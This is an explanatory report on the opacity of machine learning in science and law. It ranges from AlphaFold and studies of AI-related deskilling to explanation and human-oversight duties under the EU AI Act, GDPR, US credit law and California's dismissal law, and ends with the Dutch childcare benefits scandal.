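Florian Boge thinks she overlooks a kind of opacity special to machine learning. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, he points out that people often don't know *what* a network has learned from its data, as distinct from how it calculates. He describes an experiment in which physicists trained a network to distinguish particle collisions that involved a new particle from those that didn't. When they removed the information about certain masses from the data, the network failed, so it had evidently learned to compute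 those masses. They could discover this because they used the same masses in their own work and knew what to remove. If a network relied on a quantity for which physicists had no concept, this method wouldn't find it.

Beisbart considers a scientist who trains a network, gets a correct prediction from it and knows little else about how it works. He asks what else would have to be true for her to understand why the predicted event happened. Drawing on several existing theories of understanding, he arrives at five conditions:

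1. There is an explanation, which might contain a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, and contains nothing irrelevant.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in the main.
3. The scientist accepts it.
4. She can use it to draw conclusions.
5. She has good reasons for accepting it.

The scientist usually fails at the start, because she doesn't know whether her network contains an explanation and so has none to accept or use. More evidence that the network's predictions are accurate won't help much, because it could be making them by tracking correlations. Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that complexity isn't the real problem. A conventional weather simulation also has far too many steps for anyone to follow, but its programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it, so they know that it contains an explanation.

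Researchers have sometimes recovered a scientific law from a trained neural network. In one study that Beisbart discusses, they trained a network on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out" because the researchers had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

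He is more hopeful about what scientists can learn by running a model many times. In another study, researchers ran a machine-learning model of global temperature on data with and without the human influence on the climate, and the model reproduced the observed warming only when that influence was included. This suggests that human influence caused the warming, and nobody had to look inside the model to find that out. But the inference is safe only if no other cause changed along with the human influence, and the researchers needed to know a good deal about the climate to rule that out.

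### Protein shapes without an account of folding

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a good test of these views, because so much evidence links its predictions to real proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape often determines what the protein does. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 became the first program to predict these shapes accurately from the chain, a problem that had been open for fifty years. Boge reports that scientists have determined roughly 300,000 structures by experiment, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. He adds that it is still an open question why a protein folds as it does.

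AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. It relies heavily on comparing related proteins from different species, because two amino acids that have tended to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. These paired changes are excellent evidence of the shape, but they aren't what makes the chain fold.

The program may still have learned some physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) found that it could judge which of several candidate shapes was most realistic without the evolutionary comparisons, which suggests that it has learned something like the energy rules that govern folding. But Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) examined the intermediate steps of eight structure-prediction programs to see whether they resembled the way real proteins fold. The steps contained some information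 about folding, but a trivial classifier using features such as chain length did better. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) gave AlphaFold 2 a few proteins with mutations known to disrupt their structure, and it predicted roughly the normal shapes. Someone who understood why those proteins fold would have expected the mutations to matter, just as the hydrologist expects more water from frozen ground.

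Strong evidence for AlphaFold's predictions therefore has not led to an explanation of how proteins fold. Sullivan could fairly reply that the evidence links the program only to finished shapes, which leaves much link uncertainty about the folding process. But to reduce that uncertainty, somebody would have to find out what AlphaFold has learned and compare it with what happens in a protein. Boge and Beisbart think opacity makes this difficult, and on AlphaFold they have the better argument.

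Biologists had no complete explanation of protein folding before 2020, so AlphaFold didn't take one away, and they now have millions of predicted shapes to study. A chemist who wants a molecule that fits a particular protein may need only the protein's shape. Something would be lost if biologists stopped looking for the explanation because they could already predict the shapes.

### Mistaking access for understanding

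The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worry that scientists who use AI will think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they describe three such illusions. Scientists may overestimate how deeply they understand something because an AI system predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think the tools have no point of view, when the tools reflect their training data and their makers.

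Psychology offers some evidence for the first illusion. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented phenomena, such as a new kind of rock that glows. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, even though nobody had told them the explanation. The effect disappeared when they read that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. So people seem to confuse having access to an explanation with understanding it, and an AI system that is always available could make this worse.

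Messeri and Crockett argue that AI could make scientists overestimate how much they understand, but they didn't measure whether it does. Sloman and Rabb asked ordinary people to rate their own understanding after reading a short text. A scientist has more opportunities to find out that she is mistaken, for example when a student asks her a question. A simple test, based on Hills's list, is to change one of the causes and ask the scientist what will happen before she consults the model.

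### Skills that fade and skills that people never learn

People who rely on AI may also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. The software highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers looked only at examinations done *without* AI, and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after.

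| Colonoscopies | Number of patients | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but their detection rate without AI still fell by 6 percentage points. A drop that large could lead to deaths if it lasted. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, and something other than AI use may have changed. As the last row shows, even with AI the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. The number of examinations had also risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or their patients may have been different. The study gives hospitals good reason to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but it doesn't establish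 that AI caused the decline. It also concerns a visual skill, and a doctor could get worse at spotting adenomas while still understanding them just as well.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested understanding more directly in Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used, and let a random half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the other group scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need most for checking AI-written code. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

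Some programmers in the AI group learned a good deal. Those who asked the assistant about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, tended to score higher than those who just had it do the work. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may just have been keener to learn. The trial was also small, and because everyone took the quiz straight after a short task, it can't show whether the gap would have closed after a month of using the library at work.

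A larger experiment supports the idea that how people use AI matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students with a version designed to give hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as those who had never had a chatbot.

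Jeannot fears a loss on a larger scale. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities may train fewer students, and eventually there may be too few experts to notice when the systems are wrong. None of these studies lasted long enough to test that prediction, but it is plausible because the first tasks an institution would hand over to AI are often the ones beginners learn from.

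### What chess and Go players have learned from machines

People can gain understanding from opaque systems too. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that even the best players didn't have.

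The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity on the line it chose in a position with its activity on lines it had considered and rejected. A consistent difference might represent a concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version improved. They also discarded concepts that didn't seem new when compared with human games.

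Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve some of the remaining positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The score also measured whether they found AlphaZero's moves, which a player can do without being able to say why those moves are right. But the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list.

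The evidence from Go covers far more people. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with some moves that experts at first took for mistakes. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to assess 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier new moves had been.

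A program judged the moves, so professionals who had only memorised what such programs play would also have scored well. Memorisation could explain much of the improvement in the opening, where the same positions recur, but it is a weaker explanation for moves that nobody had played before.

In an earlier paper (2021), Shin and two colleagues found that Go players improved mainly after they could run Go programs themselves, rather than when they could only see AlphaGo's moves. Running a program showed them which continuations it had evaluated and how it rated them, and let them try a different move and see the program's reply. Go players can do this hundreds of times in an evening, whereas a biologist who wants to know why a protein folds may need months in a laboratory to test one idea.

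## When does the law require a person who can interpret the output?

A woman whose bank refuses her a loan may have a legal right to an explanation, whereas a biologist who doesn't know why a protein folds is only missing one she would like to have. Even if the bank proved that its model is right about 95% of applicants, the woman wouldn't know whether it was right about her.

Philosophers and lawyers use *contestability* for a person's ability to challenge the grounds for a decision. Accuracy can't replace it, because accuracy is measured across all applicants, while a complaint concerns one applicant's case. If the bank's records wrongly assign an applicant a debt that belongs to somebody with the same name, she is the person most likely to notice, but only if the bank tells her that a debt counted against her. The flood alarm doesn't raise this problem, since its warnings aren't decisions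 about any particular resident.

### Do people explain themselves any better?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reply that human decisions are opaque too, and that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks their argument into two steps, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Bonezzi (2022) points out that recruiters choose between candidates without explaining how they evaluated them, and reports some evidence of a double standard from three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms.

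An applicant can contest a loan refusal without anyone tracing every weight in the bank's network. It would be unfair to demand that of a bank, which can't do anything similar for its staff. Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody can inspect a loan officer's neurons, and her account of her own motives may be wrong. But if she tells an applicant that his income is too low, he can answer with a payslip, whatever her real motives were. If she then refuses him for some other reason, he can ask why she changed her mind.

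Hill answers that AI is opaque in a very different way from people, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. Scale is another reason for a higher standard. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but if all the banks buy the same score, they will all repeat the same mistake.

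### Interpreting a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for credit, jobs or public benefits. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that buys a scoring program is a deployer.

Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement concerns the output rather than the model, so the bank's staff have to know what a score of 0.8 means and what they may conclude from it. The instructions must also state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. The instructions must describe technical means of explaining individual outputs only "where applicable", so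 a bank could apparently comply with a model whose workings nobody understands.

Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

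Article 86 gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly harms her. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by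 2 August 2030.

It is less clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. *Article 113* of the amended Act, which sets the dates, postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. Read literally, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit and employment systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before then.

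The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that companies originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

### Why a formula was not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. The main ruling on what this right includes is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet counted as the decision-maker because of an earlier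 case, *SCHUFA*. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under *SCHUFA*, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or refuse a customer.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK little except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her verify this, he also wanted the company to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year.

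The Court of Justice took a different approach, reasoning that CK needs the explanation so that she can express her view and contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be concise or intelligible enough. However complex the system is, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

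Suppose a company adds up points for three factors and accepts anyone with at least 500.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 175 | 180 |
| Time at current address | 40 | 90 |
| Past payments | 225 | 230 |
| Total | 440 | 500 |

If each year at an address earns 20 points, the company could tell her that it has recorded two years at her address and would have accepted her with five years. She can answer without any algebra that she has lived there for six, which would give her 520 points and a pass.

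A company could produce the same explanation for an opaque network by rerunning it with a different number of years, so the ruling doesn't ban black boxes. But several changes might each have led to acceptance, and the company can choose which to mention. The explanation also has to be faithful to what the system did, which an applicant can't easily check. A model that people can read, as Rudin recommends for such decisions, would make checking easier.

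A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. EU countries can't exempt trade secrets in advance, as Austrian law had done.

### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they deny credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. This equal treatment answers the double-standard objection. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

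The regulation's official commentary accepts various ways of choosing the reasons, including comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In the table, she is 5 points below on income and payments but 50 below on time at her address, so the lender would give length of residence as the main reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why that counted against her, or how many more years she needed. This is less explanation than the European court suggested, but enough to make her check the date.

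A neural network has no such columns of points. The lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and different methods can give different answers. Even so, the reasons it gives must be the factors it actually considered, so a lender that can't work out why its model refused someone can't comply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

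### Firing people in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one, a term the law doesn't define, must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data the system used.

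It doesn't cover hiring either. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it would impose "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with innocuous tools.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a program that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer opens the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag to dismiss her. The review works because the reviewer checked information the program hadn't used. But the law lets reviewers use either the program's own data or other relevant information. Someone who only reread the timecards would find the same absences and might well approve the dismissal.

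### What each rule demands

| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Kind of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | What an output means, how accurate the system is and when it fails | Content understanding and reliability knowledge |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing it | The same, and how to recognise a malfunction | Content understanding and reliability knowledge |
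| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Content understanding and a little process understanding |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | The person affected | Which of her data counted, and how | Content understanding and some process understanding |
| US credit law | The applicant | The main factors that counted against her | Content understanding and a little process understanding |
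| California's law | The reviewer | What the output claims, and whether the evidence supports it | Content understanding |

The process understanding in the table concerns one decision, not the whole model. None of the rules requires explanatory understanding, so a lender can refuse people who have moved recently without knowing why they repay less often, if they do. This makes it hard for an applicant to argue that address history is a bad reason to refuse someone, though she can still show that the lender has hers wrong.

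### Oversight that people cannot carry out

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't do what most of them require. He relied partly on experiments in which people failed to notice a system's mistakes. Green argues that such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable because a human is supposedly in control. When the system goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the output instead of on the agency that bought the system.

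Article 14 is open to this criticism because knowing about automation bias doesn't make someone immune to it, and the Article doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. However, the Act also requires testing and risk management, so the overseer isn't the only safeguard.

California's law depends more on reviewers catching errors, because human review is the main thing that makes a dismissal based on an AI output lawful. If 10% of a program's flags are wrong and a reviewer approves all 200 she sees, about 20 employees will be disciplined or dismissed by mistake, and each will receive a notice confirming that a human checked the output. The employer could test whether its reviewers catch errors by including some flags it already knows are wrong. Green proposes something similar for governments. Before using a system, an agency would have to show evidence that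 its form of oversight works and then get public approval. In this report's terms, he wants reliability knowledge about the overseer as well as the machine.

His criticism applies less to rules that require reasons, because the person affected does the checking and has a strong motive to do it well. But she needs time and persistence. CK won her case in an Austrian court in October 2019 and was still trying to get the explanation in February 2025.

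### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found its use unlawful and discriminatory. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had scored high.

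An official was therefore in the loop, but had no explanation of the score to assess and could easily treat the score itself as a reason for suspicion. Many parents also couldn't find out what they were supposed to have done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left families owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

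The case supports Green, since human review didn't protect these families. It also supports the right to reasons, because a parent who knew a signature was missing could have supplied it. Under Articles 13 and 14, officials would have to receive enough information to interpret a score, and Article 86 would let parents ask what part the score had played in the decision. The GDPR right in CK's case is less certain to help. Officials reviewed the applications, so parents would have to show that those officials had drawn strongly on the scores.

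None of these rules would have prevented the demand that families repay everything over a small mistake. People had made that repayment policy, anyone could understand it, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Many families also came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies, not because of the model. They needed officials and judges who were willing to reduce the debt, and a better explanation of a risk score wouldn't have given them that.
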